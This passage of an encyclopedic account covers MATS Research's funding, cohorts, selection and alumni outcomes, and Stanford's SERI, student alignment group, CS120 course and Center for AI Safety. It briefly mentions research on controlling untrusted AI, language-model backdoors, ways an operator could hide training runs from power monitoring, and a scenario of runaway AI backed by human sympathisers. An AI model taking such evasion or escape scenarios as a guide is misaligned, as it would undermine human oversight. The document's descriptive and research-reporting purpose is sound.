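Open Philanthropy made its first direct grant to MATS Research that summer. The new charity reported $6.3 million of income for 2024. Nearly two-thirds came directly from Open Philanthropy, or 88% if the money from BERI also originated there. MATS had its own board and bank account, but it depended on one donor almost as heavily as SERI had.

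The transfer was also incomplete. AI Safety Support received 48% of the $6.5 million that Open Philanthropy is known to have granted for MATS in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* covers the same two cohorts as the grant to MATS Research, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* records another payment in October. BERI sent a further $450,000 in March 2025, two months before Open Philanthropy made a much larger general support grant to MATS Research.

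## MATS as an independent organisation, 2024 to 2026

MATS had to ration places in 2023, but within two years of leaving BERI it had far more money. Its operating budget in 2024 was $2.9 million, according to Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*. In 2025 it received $20.9 million in cash donations, more than three times what it received in donations in 2024. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave $20.0 million of this, or 96%, so MATS depended on them even more heavily as it grew.

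AI companies have given MATS computing credits, not cash. MATS values the credits at $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in March 2026. These amounts are small compared with Open Philanthropy's funding, but the same companies also provide many of the mentors and later hire some of the scholars.

### Legal form, staff and offices

MATS Research is a public charity in the United States and controls a British company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that non-profits often use. Ryan Kidd is now its chief executive and president.

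MATS lists about 70 staff, up from eight when it described itself to donors on Manifund after the fourth cohort. Nearly 30 are research managers, who do much of what the Scholar Support coaches used to do. They meet most scholars and mentors every week, help plan the research and try to remove obstacles. Many previously worked in other fields. One spent seven years analysing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, and two worked at the US State Department.

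After the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors told MATS that research management had let them get a median of 10% more done, and they valued it at a median of $3,000.

The board has changed since 2024 and now appears to consist of Michael Aird; Abi Olvera; Connor Campbell, who chairs the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact; and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Shlegeris has also mentored MATS scholars, so he has an interest in how the program allocates places. MATS publishes its bylaws and a conflict-of-interest policy.

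Scholars work in Berkeley or London, and most choose Berkeley. London suits those whose mentor is there. MATS also suggests London to people who cannot get a US visa, though it offers no help with British visas.

### Length, pay and the next intake

The eleventh cohort finished on 4 December 2026. It was the first to run in autumn, because MATS had moved from two cohorts a year to three.

| | Autumn 2026 | Winter 2027 | Summer 2027 |
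|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 28 September to 4 December | 19 January to 10 April | 1 June to 20 August |
| Length | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | About 12 weeks |
| Stipend | $5,000 a month | $6,400 a month | $19,200 in total |
| Computing budget | $8,000 a month | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical work | $24,000 in total |
| Applications | Closed 7 June 2026 | Closed 6 September 2026 | Open 17 December 2026 |

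MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel. It will spend up to $43,200 per scholar on stipends and computing alone in summer 2027. In 2023, it put the full cost per scholar, excluding staff time, at $35,000. Much of the increase is for experiments, which the 2021 scholars, who read and wrote at home, hardly needed.

After the main program, scholars can apply for an extension. It used to last four months, and 36 scholars were on it in spring 2024. It now lasts six to twelve months. For winter 2027 scholars, MATS offers $7,680 a month during the extension, 20% more than in the main program. MATS says more than 80% of scholars who apply for an extension get one. A scholar can therefore spend more than a year on MATS funding, which matters for the alumni figures.

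### Growth and selection

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | — |
| 3rd, winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | — |
| 4th, summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 |
| 5th, winter 2023–24 | At least 56 | — | — |
| 6th, summer 2024 | — | — | 1,184 |
| 7th, winter 2024–25 | About 80 expected | — | 878 |
| 8th, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 |
| 9th, winter 2025–26 | — | — | 1,296 |
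| 10th, summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | 2,210 |

The figures for the tenth cohort come from MATS's *Summer 2026*, which calls that cohort the largest so far. MATS's *Autumn 2026* gives no size for the eleventh. The application counts from the sixth cohort onwards come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's own data. Its text says the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree grew, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%.

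The number of mentors at MATS has grown faster than the number of scholars. MATS had four scholars per mentor in summer 2023, but planned to have almost one mentor per scholar in summer 2026. Many mentors now share a group of scholars, so scholars don't necessarily each have their own mentor.

MATS has become harder to get into. It accepted 15% of applicants for training in summer 2023 and made offers to about 5% in summer 2026. MATS had told donors on Manifund that it avoided poor choices by deferring to mentors on which applicants to select, but for the tenth cohort it first reviewed all applicants centrally.

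*MATS fellow selection* (2026), another unsigned analysis, describes the selection process. A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed. For experimental research, half the score was for research skills, 35% for technical ability and 15% for soft skills. About 600 applicants reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers. MATS does not let applicants use language models to write their answers unless a test explicitly allows it.

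The analysis also checked whether the selection had worked in earlier cohorts. In three of them, scores on a standard programming test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings of the scholars. The test may be more useful than this suggests, because most weak programmers had already been screened out, so the remaining scores varied less. All the information in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Applicants for experimental work in winter 2027 still had to take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment.

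### From alignment theory to security

Theory was already no longer central by summer 2023. The next cohort leaned heavily towards interpretability, which MATS counted in 52% of the final presentations. The organisers decided this was too much, and planned to bring in more governance mentors and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors.

The balance of subjects had changed by the eighth cohort, whose posters MATS (2025) sorted by topic. Oversight and control, meaning ways to catch or limit harmful behaviour by an AI system that its developers cannot trust, had 21 posters. Evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do, had 14. Interpretability had 11, about a sixth of the total, followed by the theory of agents with nine and governance and strategy with eight. Security had its own category.

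One governance poster was about how long countries could rely on a treaty to pause AI development before someone's progress made it unsafe to continue. A security project measured how much money an AI agent could make by exploiting flaws in blockchain-based financial programs. These topics are very different from those on Hubinger's reading list, but MATS still includes theoretical work. In summer 2026, one mentor was looking for scholars to study when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and judged applicants roughly by "philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

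In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which MATS lists among its scholars' work, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham present a program that could help an inspector detect a large training run without trusting the company that operates the computers. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, so the building's electricity use has a rhythm. The program tracks that rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

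An operator could try to hide a run by making its cycles very different in size. The strongest version of this trick hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, reaching the same result with the trick also took roughly twice as much computing or more. If that holds in real data centres, a simple power meter could help enforce a treaty.

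MATS changed its name twice as its work changed. The first change added an ampersand before "Theory", and the second removed "Theory". MATS still used the name with the ampersand in August 2025, but by May 2026 it had become "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security". The acronym stayed the same, which must have helped people recognise it, though the T and the S now stand for new words.

Since autumn 2026, scholars have been able to apply in seven areas: experimental work, theory, forecasting, policy, systems security, biosecurity, and founding or running organisations. Biosecurity brings MATS closer to SERI's original range of topics. One autumn mentor wanted research on stockpiling protective equipment against engineered pathogens, which would have suited SERI's 2021 summer fellowship.

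### Finding readable features in a language model

The move into interpretability produced some of MATS's most influential research. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, addresses the problem that a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which one of the first scholars had encountered in 2021. Of the paper's five authors, MATS names Cunningham as the MATS scholar.

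Reading such neurons one at a time explains little about what a model is doing. One possible cause is "superposition", in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature might be a topic, a grammatical role or a piece of computer code. The network gives each feature a direction across many neurons instead of a neuron of its own.

Two neurons can represent three features, for example. Their activity can be plotted as a point on a flat sheet, with each feature represented by one of three arrows drawn from the centre, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its arrow is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5. Ignoring negative readings therefore recovers the right feature. If two features are active at once, their readings interfere with each other, so the arrangement works best when few features are active at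 a time.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to recover these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activity inside a language model. It works in two steps:

1. It turns the model's activity into a list of feature strengths, which can be longer than the list of neurons.
2. It uses those strengths to rebuild the original activity.

Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activity plus a penalty that grows with the feature strengths. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use every feature a little each time. The penalty makes it learn to describe each moment with a few strong features, which researchers don't specify in advance.

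The researchers found that these features were easier to interpret than directions from other methods, according to an automated score. An interpretable feature might still have no effect on what the model does, so they also tested the features on a task in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. The features let them locate the causes of the model's answer more precisely than earlier ways of dividing up its activity.

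This gave other researchers a method they could apply to larger models without labelling anything by hand, though it did not make a whole language model understandable. Two scholars in the eighth cohort instead used sparse autoencoders to find patterns in large collections of text.

### What alumni do next

On its page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS reports 631 participants since 2021 and says 75% of alumni now work in the field. On a newer application page, it limits that figure to people who took part before 2026. MATS doesn't explain on either page how it calculated the figure. In its earlier call for summer 2026 applications, it put the share at about 80%. The figure may be lower now because alumni have left the field or because MATS has changed whom it counts.

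*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found that 78% of its 72 respondents were working on alignment in 2024, including 29% doing independent research, which is often less secure than a job. But 54% of those invited did not reply. The share of everyone invited who worked on alignment would be 36% if none of the non-respondents did, and 90% if all of them did.

The second was a survey MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the 123 replies, gives no response rate. MATS had about 446 past scholars at the time, so if it asked them all, about 28% replied. According to the analysis, the survey attracted people who were successful and still involved, so the results are an upper limit.

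Even so, the survey results are hard to use. According to the text, from 50% to 80% or more of respondents were at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort, but the figures in the table average 95%. The table covers 106 people, 33 of whom came from the summer 2025 cohort or its extension. Those 33 were still in MATS or had only just finished when the survey went out, which is too soon to learn much about their careers.

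The third study, *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, came from outside MATS and examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80% of former fellows across the nine programs still worked in AI safety. The author called the result preliminary because AI tools had extracted some of the data and deciding who worked in the field required judgement. The profiles covered perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who left the field may have been less likely to mention a fellowship.

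Alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and many smaller groups. Some have joined Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder, and others returned to universities. MATS told donors that it still counted these people as successes if they did more relevant research or gained skills that could get them hired in alignment later. This standard is reasonable for individuals, but it makes failure hard to define.

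About 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active, according to MATS, and alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives in all. Apollo Research, an alignment organisation in London, is probably the best known. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, was in the third cohort and has written that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explained that founders have to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them see one another's work before committing.

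Leap Labs also came out of MATS, and its former head of research now works in MATS's London office. Thomas Larsen, who was in the second and third cohorts, founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. A later leader of the center is now a research manager at MATS.

The program's scholars have contributed to more than 220 publications with over 19,000 citations. These figures reflect their involvement in influential work more than their own output. For example, the paper on sycophancy, one of the most cited, has 19 authors, only one of whom was a MATS scholar.

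### Why 75% is not the program's effect

The effect of MATS on careers is the difference between what scholars did and what they would have done without it, and nobody can observe the latter directly. Suppose 90 of the 120 scholars in a cohort go on to work in AI safety. If 72 of them would have done so anyway, MATS added 18 people to the field. If only 36 would have, it added 54. The published share is 75% either way, but a donor would have paid three times as much for each additional researcher in the first case.

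Many scholars would probably have entered the field without MATS. They apply because they already want to work on AI safety, and MATS looks for that motivation. It accepts about one in twenty applicants, selecting for research skill and technical ability, which employers also want. In the LinkedIn study, 15% of MATS alumni had already completed another AI safety fellowship.

In the outside study, nine programs with different lengths, subjects and teaching methods had about the same retention, on average, as MATS. They might all be equally effective, but it is at least as likely that they recruit similar people, most of whom would stay in the field after any of them.

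Alumni can also estimate the effect themselves. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure combines two quite different answers, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better. Among those who had got past a first interview for a job, 8% said MATS had not helped. Alumni who enjoyed the program and made friends through it are not neutral judges, but they know things about their own plans that outsiders don't.

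Some respondents were less positive. One said MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. Another said they would have spent the time learning to program. These effects would also not show up in a count of who works in the field.

A lottery would be the best test of the program's effect. Many applicants near the cutoff must look about equally good to the mentors, so MATS could offer places to half of them at random. It would then have to follow both groups for several years, including the people who ignore its surveys. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points either way, so one cohort would not be enough. Some applicants who lost the lottery would reapply or join other programs, so the comparison would measure what a place at MATS adds beyond the available alternatives.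 That is probably what funders most need to know.

MATS could learn something about its program's effect without a lottery by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. Since applications predict mentors' ratings poorly, people just above and below the cutoff may not differ much.

MATS does not seem to have published either comparison. Its selection analysis covers who gets in and how mentors rate them, but not what happens to rejected applicants. The LinkedIn study's author wrote that several fellowship leaders badly wanted to know their programs' true effect, and asked for help measuring it.

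Even a good estimate of MATS's effect on individuals would not establish its effect on the field. If an alumnus takes a job that another capable researcher would have filled, MATS has changed who does the work more than how much of it gets done. New organisations like Apollo are better evidence of a wider effect because they create jobs.

### Criticisms since 2023

One objection to MATS is that it supplies staff to the companies building the most powerful AI systems. It places scholars with mentors at those companies, and advertised its Anthropic group in autumn 2026 partly by noting that its scholars often find long-term work at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

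MATS replies that its alumni mostly do safety work wherever they are. In the 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents was working on making AI more capable. Two late respondents were too, which raises the total to three of 74, or 4%. A reader of *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* asked how many alumni worked at the large AI companies in any role. MATS answered that it was researching where each person had gone and would publish that separately. The 2025 analysis puts about 81% of respondents at such companies and 95% at safety organisations, so the categories must overlap heavily or contain errors.

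These numbers cannot settle the main disagreement, which is whether safety researchers who join AI companies do more good than harm. Researchers inside a company can study its newest models and may change how it trains them. They may also make its products easier to sell and give it a reason to say the risks are under control. Someone who thinks these harms outweigh the benefits will count a move to Anthropic's safety team as a loss, even if the researcher is sincere.

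A critic who worked in AI policy argued that the big companies can already attract and pay excellent technical people, while governments struggle to. MATS had found that its scholars liked the idea of government institutes or evaluation groups but would rather continue their existing research. The critic answered that the scholars' interests depended on whom MATS selected. MATS has since expanded its policy work and now seeks people with experience in national security and US-China relations.

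Another worry is that a few mentors decide what a generation of researchers will study. In 2023 the organisers said they had turned down hardly any prospective mentors, but that is no longer true. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and together wanted 223 scholars, but MATS had only about 80 places for scholars. For the following summer, 115 people applied to be mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and the cohort had 57. MATS's choice of mentors now has a real effect on which ideas get attention.

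MATS bases those choices on the opinions of outside experts with different views of alignment. In the comments on its selection process, one reader objected that MATS described these experts only in general terms, such as having worked at a large AI company, and asked it to publish their names so that people could judge them and hold them to account. This seems a fair request, since it is hard to verify that an anonymous panel is varied. Interpretability did fall from half of one cohort's presentations to a sixth of a later cohort's posters, which shows that MATS can change the mix of research.

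Within a project, scholars may also defer too much to their mentors. MATS tells them to "download but don't defer", and several have changed mentors when their interests diverged. How much freedom scholars have depends on the mentor. In autumn 2026, one cybersecurity group assigned the project but let scholars decide how to do it, while a biosecurity mentor invited scholars to suggest their own ideas. Anthropic's mentors presented a range of projects, and scholars had about a week to try some before choosing.

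*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* criticises MATS and similar programs, arguing that almost all of them train researchers even though few people in the field think research is the career most short of people. MATS has partly accepted this. Its new track for founders and organisers accepts people who have never done research and is based on the view that the bottleneck is "increasingly organizational". The first scholars on that track finished in December 2026, so it is too early to say what they will build.

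## What remained at Stanford, 2022 to 2026

SERI lost its alignment program when MATS left, but in 2026 it still held a yearly conference and paid Stanford students to do summer research. It had also started its own research project on how one disaster might set off another. Other people at Stanford also worked on AI safety through a student group, a computer science course and an engineering centre that is older than SERI.

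### Disasters that set off other disasters

SERI held its third conference from 20 to 22 April 2023 and later published the papers as *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, which has 19 chapters between its introduction and conclusion. Judging by the titles, two chapters are mainly about AI (one on the psychological effects of very disruptive AI, the other on fairness), and none is about alignment. The rest include a chapter on how a nuclear winter would affect a planet already under environmental strain, a proposal for an international panel on global catastrophic risks, and an essay by Paul Edwards on whether climate change is ungovernable.

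Trond Arne Undheim, a futurist and then a research scholar at SERI, wrote the conclusion and a chapter about his own project, *Scenarios 2075* (2023), which came out that September. Stephen Luby was the project's principal investigator. According to SERI's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*, the project's premise was that people who study each danger separately miss how dangers reinforce one another. In *How Cascading Risks from Technology, Geopolitics, and Ecology Accumulate* (2023), Undheim argued that even a medium-sized risk could contribute to a catastrophe, depending on the order of events and how strongly they interact.

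Undheim wrote five scenarios that end in 2075: a climate cataclysm, a world war, a boom in technology followed by collapse, runaway AI, and an escape of synthetic organisms. SERI turned them into videos and invited people to take a 20-minute survey about them. It also planned focus groups with a custom board game. Respondents volunteered, and SERI particularly wanted futurists, activists and others already involved with such risks, so the answers can't show what experts in general believe.

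In Undheim's AI scenario, AI systems become unstoppable around 2050 because some groups of people agree with what they think are the systems' aims, and finance and help them. This differs from the maze example in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, where training produces a program with the wrong goal.

Undheim and Ahmad (2024) then quantified the five scenarios in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*. They chose 19 indicators, such as economic growth and trade as a share of the economy, and adjusted each indicator's curve at the dates of a scenario's main events. They also combined the scenarios to see what would happen if several catastrophes struck between 2025 and 2075. They counted an impact as "high" if it changed an indicator's annual growth rate by 50%, which usually meant slower growth rather than decline. For example, an economy growing at 3%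 a year would slow to 1.5%, and after 25 years it would have grown by 45% instead of more than doubling.

In Undheim and Ahmad's model, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years. If several happen close together around 2050, a long depression may follow, with no visible recovery in that time. They then added a modest interaction effect, so that each catastrophe made the others worse. With three to five catastrophes at once, economic decline alone put humanity on a path towards extinction.

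That last result depends heavily on the interaction effect, which Undheim and Ahmad assumed and did not measure. The model also leaves out deaths. Output in the United States fell by nearly 30% in the Great Depression, and the country recovered, so a falling economic curve is weak evidence of extinction. Undheim and Ahmad acknowledged that they were modelling steep declines, not extinction, and called for later work to include mortality. Their paper gives some reason to worry more about disasters that coincide than about the same disasters spread over a century, but only weak support for the figure of three to five.

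SERI also published *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*. The *Existential Risks* page of Luby's research group, the Luby Lab, lists 11 selected publications for 2024. Undheim wrote or co-wrote five of them, and six have AI or language models in the title. None of the three publications listed for 2025 has either in its title. One is about flooding and the mental health of adolescents in Bangladesh, which is closer to Luby's work as an epidemiologist.

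### The symposia of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 SERI's yearly event was a one-day symposium on campus, with speakers mainly from the San Francisco Bay Area. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2025* gives the date as 4 April and the subject as the risks that arise where global problems meet the policies meant to solve them. The first 180 people could attend for free, and others could watch online.

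The next symposium, on 3 April 2026, was about emerging technologies, and in-person registration filled up in advance. Leaving out the opening and closing remarks, SERI scheduled eight sessions:

| Subject | Sessions | Minutes | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2 | 90 | 4 |
| Biological threats | 2 | 75 | 4 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 1 | 45 | 3 |
| Energy and the environment | 1 | 30 | 1 |
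| More than one threat | 2 | 75 | 4 |

AI got more time than any other threat, but less than a third of the total. The share rises to 38% if Stuart Russell's opening talk is counted as AI. Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, works on AI, but his talk was about emerging technology and existential risk in general.

There were 18 speakers, including two in the closing session. Eight were from Stanford, counting Ken Bernard of the Hoover Institution, a policy institute on the campus. Three came from UC Berkeley and two from the research organisation RAND. Four worked for companies or non-profits, three of them in biosecurity, and one came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

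Russell was the only speaker from a computer science department. The Stanford scholars who spoke about AI discussed its politics and its effects on society. Colin Kahl of the Freeman Spogli Institute discussed geopolitics with RAND's Barry Pavel, and the political scientist Rob Reich shared a session on social effects with Florence G'sell of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Nobody on the program came from an AI company or an alignment organisation. This suits an initiative based in a centre for international security, but Russell's half hour was the only session that might have explained how researchers try to align AI systems.

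People from SERI's early years also took part. Luby helped close the day, and Russell and the arms-control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller had both spoken at the first conference in 2021. The organisers added a poster session where, according to the notice *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, attendees could see student research for the first time.

### The summer fellowship on campus

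After a worldwide online program in 2021 and a summer in Berkeley in 2022, SERI went back to funding only Stanford students. It described the 2025 fellowship as "currently only open to Stanford students", which suggests it might widen the program again. CISAC handled applications for 2026 and gave more detailed terms.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
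| Open to | Stanford students | Stanford students | Stanford students enrolled the following year |
| Place | Online | Not stated | Encina Hall, Stanford |
| Stipend | $7,500 for undergraduates | Not stated | $8,000 |

SERI fellows received $800 a week in 2026, 7% more than in 2020. US consumer prices rose by more than a quarter over the same period, so the stipend fell in real terms. It was also half of what MATS is offering for summer 2027, but MATS looks for people who can already do research, while a SERI fellow may be a first-year student finding out what research is like.

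Fellows in 2026 had to be on campus full time, attend weekly seminars, and finish with a poster and a presentation. The enrolment rule excluded graduating students unless they were staying at Stanford for a master's degree. The excluded students could have gone straight into a job in the field. The students SERI accepted would return to campus in the autumn, where they might interest their classmates in the field or start a longer project with a professor.

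CISAC's listing had 164 applications. SERI does not appear to have published the number of fellows. If it took 10 to 20, as it planned to in 2020, it accepted 6% to 12% of applicants.

Luby and Edwards still lead SERI as co-directors, according to Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People*. SERI's current budget and donors do not seem to be public. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.5 million in January 2021 and later another $630,000 for general support, a total of $2.13 million. That does not include the $250,000 that Stanford received in 2019, before SERI had a name. As of July 2025, Open Philanthropy listed no newer grants to SERI. SERI could probably keep running on a small budget, since 20 stipends cost $160,000 and the university provides the rooms.

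### Stanford AI Alignment

In spring 2022, the organisers of Stanford Effective Altruism, the student group that had helped create SERI, decided to move its AI activities into a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA). Over the previous year, they had held more and more events about AI. These attracted students the organisers had never met, some of whom had considered the group's introductory program and decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some existing members felt the group no longer had room for other causes.

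Gabriel Mukobi, a computer science student, took it on. He had been more concerned with animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Mukobi, in *The Tree of Life*, described a plan with four stages, which he named after the parts of a tree:

1. **Soil.** The group would reach as many students as possible through mass emails and short visits to lectures, and invite them to an hour's introduction with free food and books.
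2. **Roots.** Those who were interested would join a reading group, usually following AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course from which MATS recruited its first scholars. Mukobi expected many to find that the work was not for them.
3. **Trunk.** The most promising would become core members, with regular one-to-one advice and weekly sessions where they worked side by side and told each other their goals. The aim was to get each of them a useful job in alignment.
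4. **Branches.** Members who found jobs would come back as mentors and guests.

Mukobi calculated that an organiser working ten hours a week could support 16 readers and 5 core members, so four organisers could support 64 readers and 20 core members. He wanted to judge the group mainly by how many students went into alignment because of it. Commenters on the plan included Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, who had started MATS the previous autumn.

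One objection was that the group might train people who went on to make AI more powerful. Mukobi thought it could steer most of them away from such work. He argued that even if the group produced equal numbers of safety and capabilities researchers, the safety field would gain, because one more person makes a bigger difference in a small field than in a crowded one. Ryan Kidd defended MATS in much the same way a year later.

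#### Why the group avoided sceptical professors

Mukobi planned to avoid "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning those who did not think alignment was worth working on. He worried that a visible alignment group might get a bad reputation among them before it had earned a good one. SAIA would still ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes. He intended the policy to last only until the group had a better reputation or the two research communities had grown closer.

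This made sense for a new group with a few part-time organisers, who could achieve more with undecided students than with established opponents. But it also meant that students would mostly have to look on their own for the criticisms of the sceptical professors, who knew a great deal about how AI systems work. Mukobi also wanted SAIA to gain reputation and connections by becoming part of SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, both of which were run by professors.

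#### What became of it

By July 2023, 100 students had completed SAIA's introductory and intermediate discussion courses, according to the Anchorage Daily News. That was a large number for a first year, and not far below what Mukobi estimated four organisers could handle over two terms. The student-led seminar counted for course credit, and Mukobi had advertised it with free bubble tea. His own test was how many of the students changed their career plans because of SAIA, but that number does not seem to be public.

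The newspaper also reported that SERI sponsored a student group for AI safety, presumably SAIA, so the link Mukobi had hoped for came about in some form. In June 2023 he called the first academic year quite successful but said the group had departed from parts of his plan. He finished a master's degree at Stanford and later described his research as technical AI governance, meaning technical work that helps governments regulate AI. He has worked on it with Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, both at UC Berkeley.

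Stanford AI Alignment still had a page on the EA Forum in June 2026. The group's mission was to get students into AI safety careers faster, build a community at Stanford and do research. The page showed no upcoming events, but this is weak evidence that the group had become inactive, because the academic year was ending.

### The alignment course

In 2023 Edwards announced that a new postdoctoral fellow would teach a class on alignment in the computer science department. He said it would be "a regular Stanford class", not one run by students or outside experts. SERI had been looking since 2021 for money for a postdoctoral researcher who could also teach.

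The fellow was Max Lamparth, who completed a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich in August 2023. According to Stanford University's *Max Lamparth*, he held his fellowship jointly at CISAC, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and SERI. His advisers were Luby, Edwards and the computer scientist Clark Barrett. He created the course CS120, "Introduction to AI Safety".

The course's schedule for autumn 2024 has 19 sessions, 13 taught by Lamparth and six by guests. The course starts with what "safe" means, then covers reward functions (the scores that training is designed to raise) and how developers can get human preferences into an AI system. Later sessions cover the effects of training data, inputs designed to make a model fail, ways of looking inside a network, and governance. The last lecture is about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that do things their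 supervisors cannot easily check.

Much of the material in CS120 overlaps with what MATS scholars study, but the course is more academic. Most of the readings are technical research papers, and the course emphasizes present methods and their limits. Students take weekly quizzes and review each other's work. A final project, which may be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, counts for a third of the grade. CS120 prepares students to judge the research for themselves, whatever they do afterwards, while SAIA's reading groups tried to find future alignment researchers.

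Lamparth's own research included backdoors in language models, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. He, Mukobi and Ann-Katrin Reuel were among the six researchers who wrote *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Reuel was a doctoral student at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and gave a guest lecture in CS120. The subject suited CISAC, and the paper brought together people from SERI, the student group and the engineering school.

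In February 2026, the Center listed CS120 as an autumn course taught by Lamparth. Stanford's profile of him now lists him as a former fellow, so someone else may have taken over the course since.

### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety opened in 2018, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, two years before SERI. It belongs to the School of Engineering and is separate from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, which Zhang helped start. Mukobi called his group's subject "alignment" partly so people would not confuse it with the Stanford centre's work.

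Many of the centre's researchers study machines whose failures could kill people, such as aircraft, self-driving cars and surgical robots. An engineer can test such a system on a million cases and still miss the one that causes a crash. Barrett and others therefore use formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a system behaves correctly for every input in a given range.

This is hard for neural networks, many of which consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each unit has two possible states, so 30 units have over a billion combinations. David Dill, an emeritus professor at the centre, helped develop Reluplex, an algorithm that can complete such a proof without checking every combination.

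A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers can write one for an aircraft system, for example that it must never tell the pilot to climb towards a plane directly overhead, but nobody knows how to write an equation for what a chatbot's users intend. Verification can therefore show that a system meets its specification, but it doesn't solve the outer alignment problem, in which the specification itself is wrong.

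Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) gives the research subjects of its directors and affiliated faculty, who include:

| Researcher | Subject |
|---|---|
| Clark Barrett | Proving properties of neural networks |
| Grace Gao | Navigation and the safety of autonomous systems |
| Mykel Kochenderfer | Making safe decisions under uncertainty |
| Somil Bansal, Marco Pavone | Keeping robots and self-driving cars out of dangerous states |
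| Jose Blanchet | Models that still work when conditions change |
| Emma Brunskill | Reinforcement learning with safety limits |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Robots that interact safely with people |
| Mac Schwager | Safe coordination among several robots |
| Madeleine Udell | Machine learning that people can interpret |
| Nina Vasan | Effects of AI on mental health |
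| James Zou | Bias, safety tests for language models, and watermarks for AI output |

Luby and Edwards are affiliated too, and the centre counts SERI among its partner organisations.

Alignment in the sense used at MATS is a small part of this. Of the 39 graduate students the centre lists, two give AI alignment as their subject. One of them, Scott Viteri, shared a $153,820 grant for alignment research with Barrett. Open Philanthropy paid the grant to Stanford, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University* page. A few other students work on related questions, such as how language models fail when they reason.

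The centre has a wider range of funders than SERI or MATS. Companies can join for $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year, and those that pay $300,000 can help define research projects. The centre publishes the results and releases its software as open source. Its sponsors have included Ford, Siemens, two US government agencies and Open Philanthropy. A company that makes self-driving trucks has more reason to pay for research on those trucks than for work on whether a future AI system might deceive its developers, which may partly explain the centre's balance of subjects.

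Language models had become more prominent by the centre's annual meeting on 5 October 2026. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* lists talks by the head of safeguards at Anthropic and the head of safety at Cohere, another AI company. A third speaker, Hamed Hassani of the University of Pennsylvania, spoke about attacks spread across several AI agents.

Houjun (Jack) Liu, the student chosen to give his own talk, works with Kochenderfer, who contributed to the international standard for aircraft collision avoidance. Liu spoke on adaptive stress testing, a method of searching for a system's most likely failures, which researchers first used on aircraft software. He was applying it to language models to make them safer and less deceptive. Such work brings the centre closer to alignment research using methods its engineers already had.

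### Advice to governments

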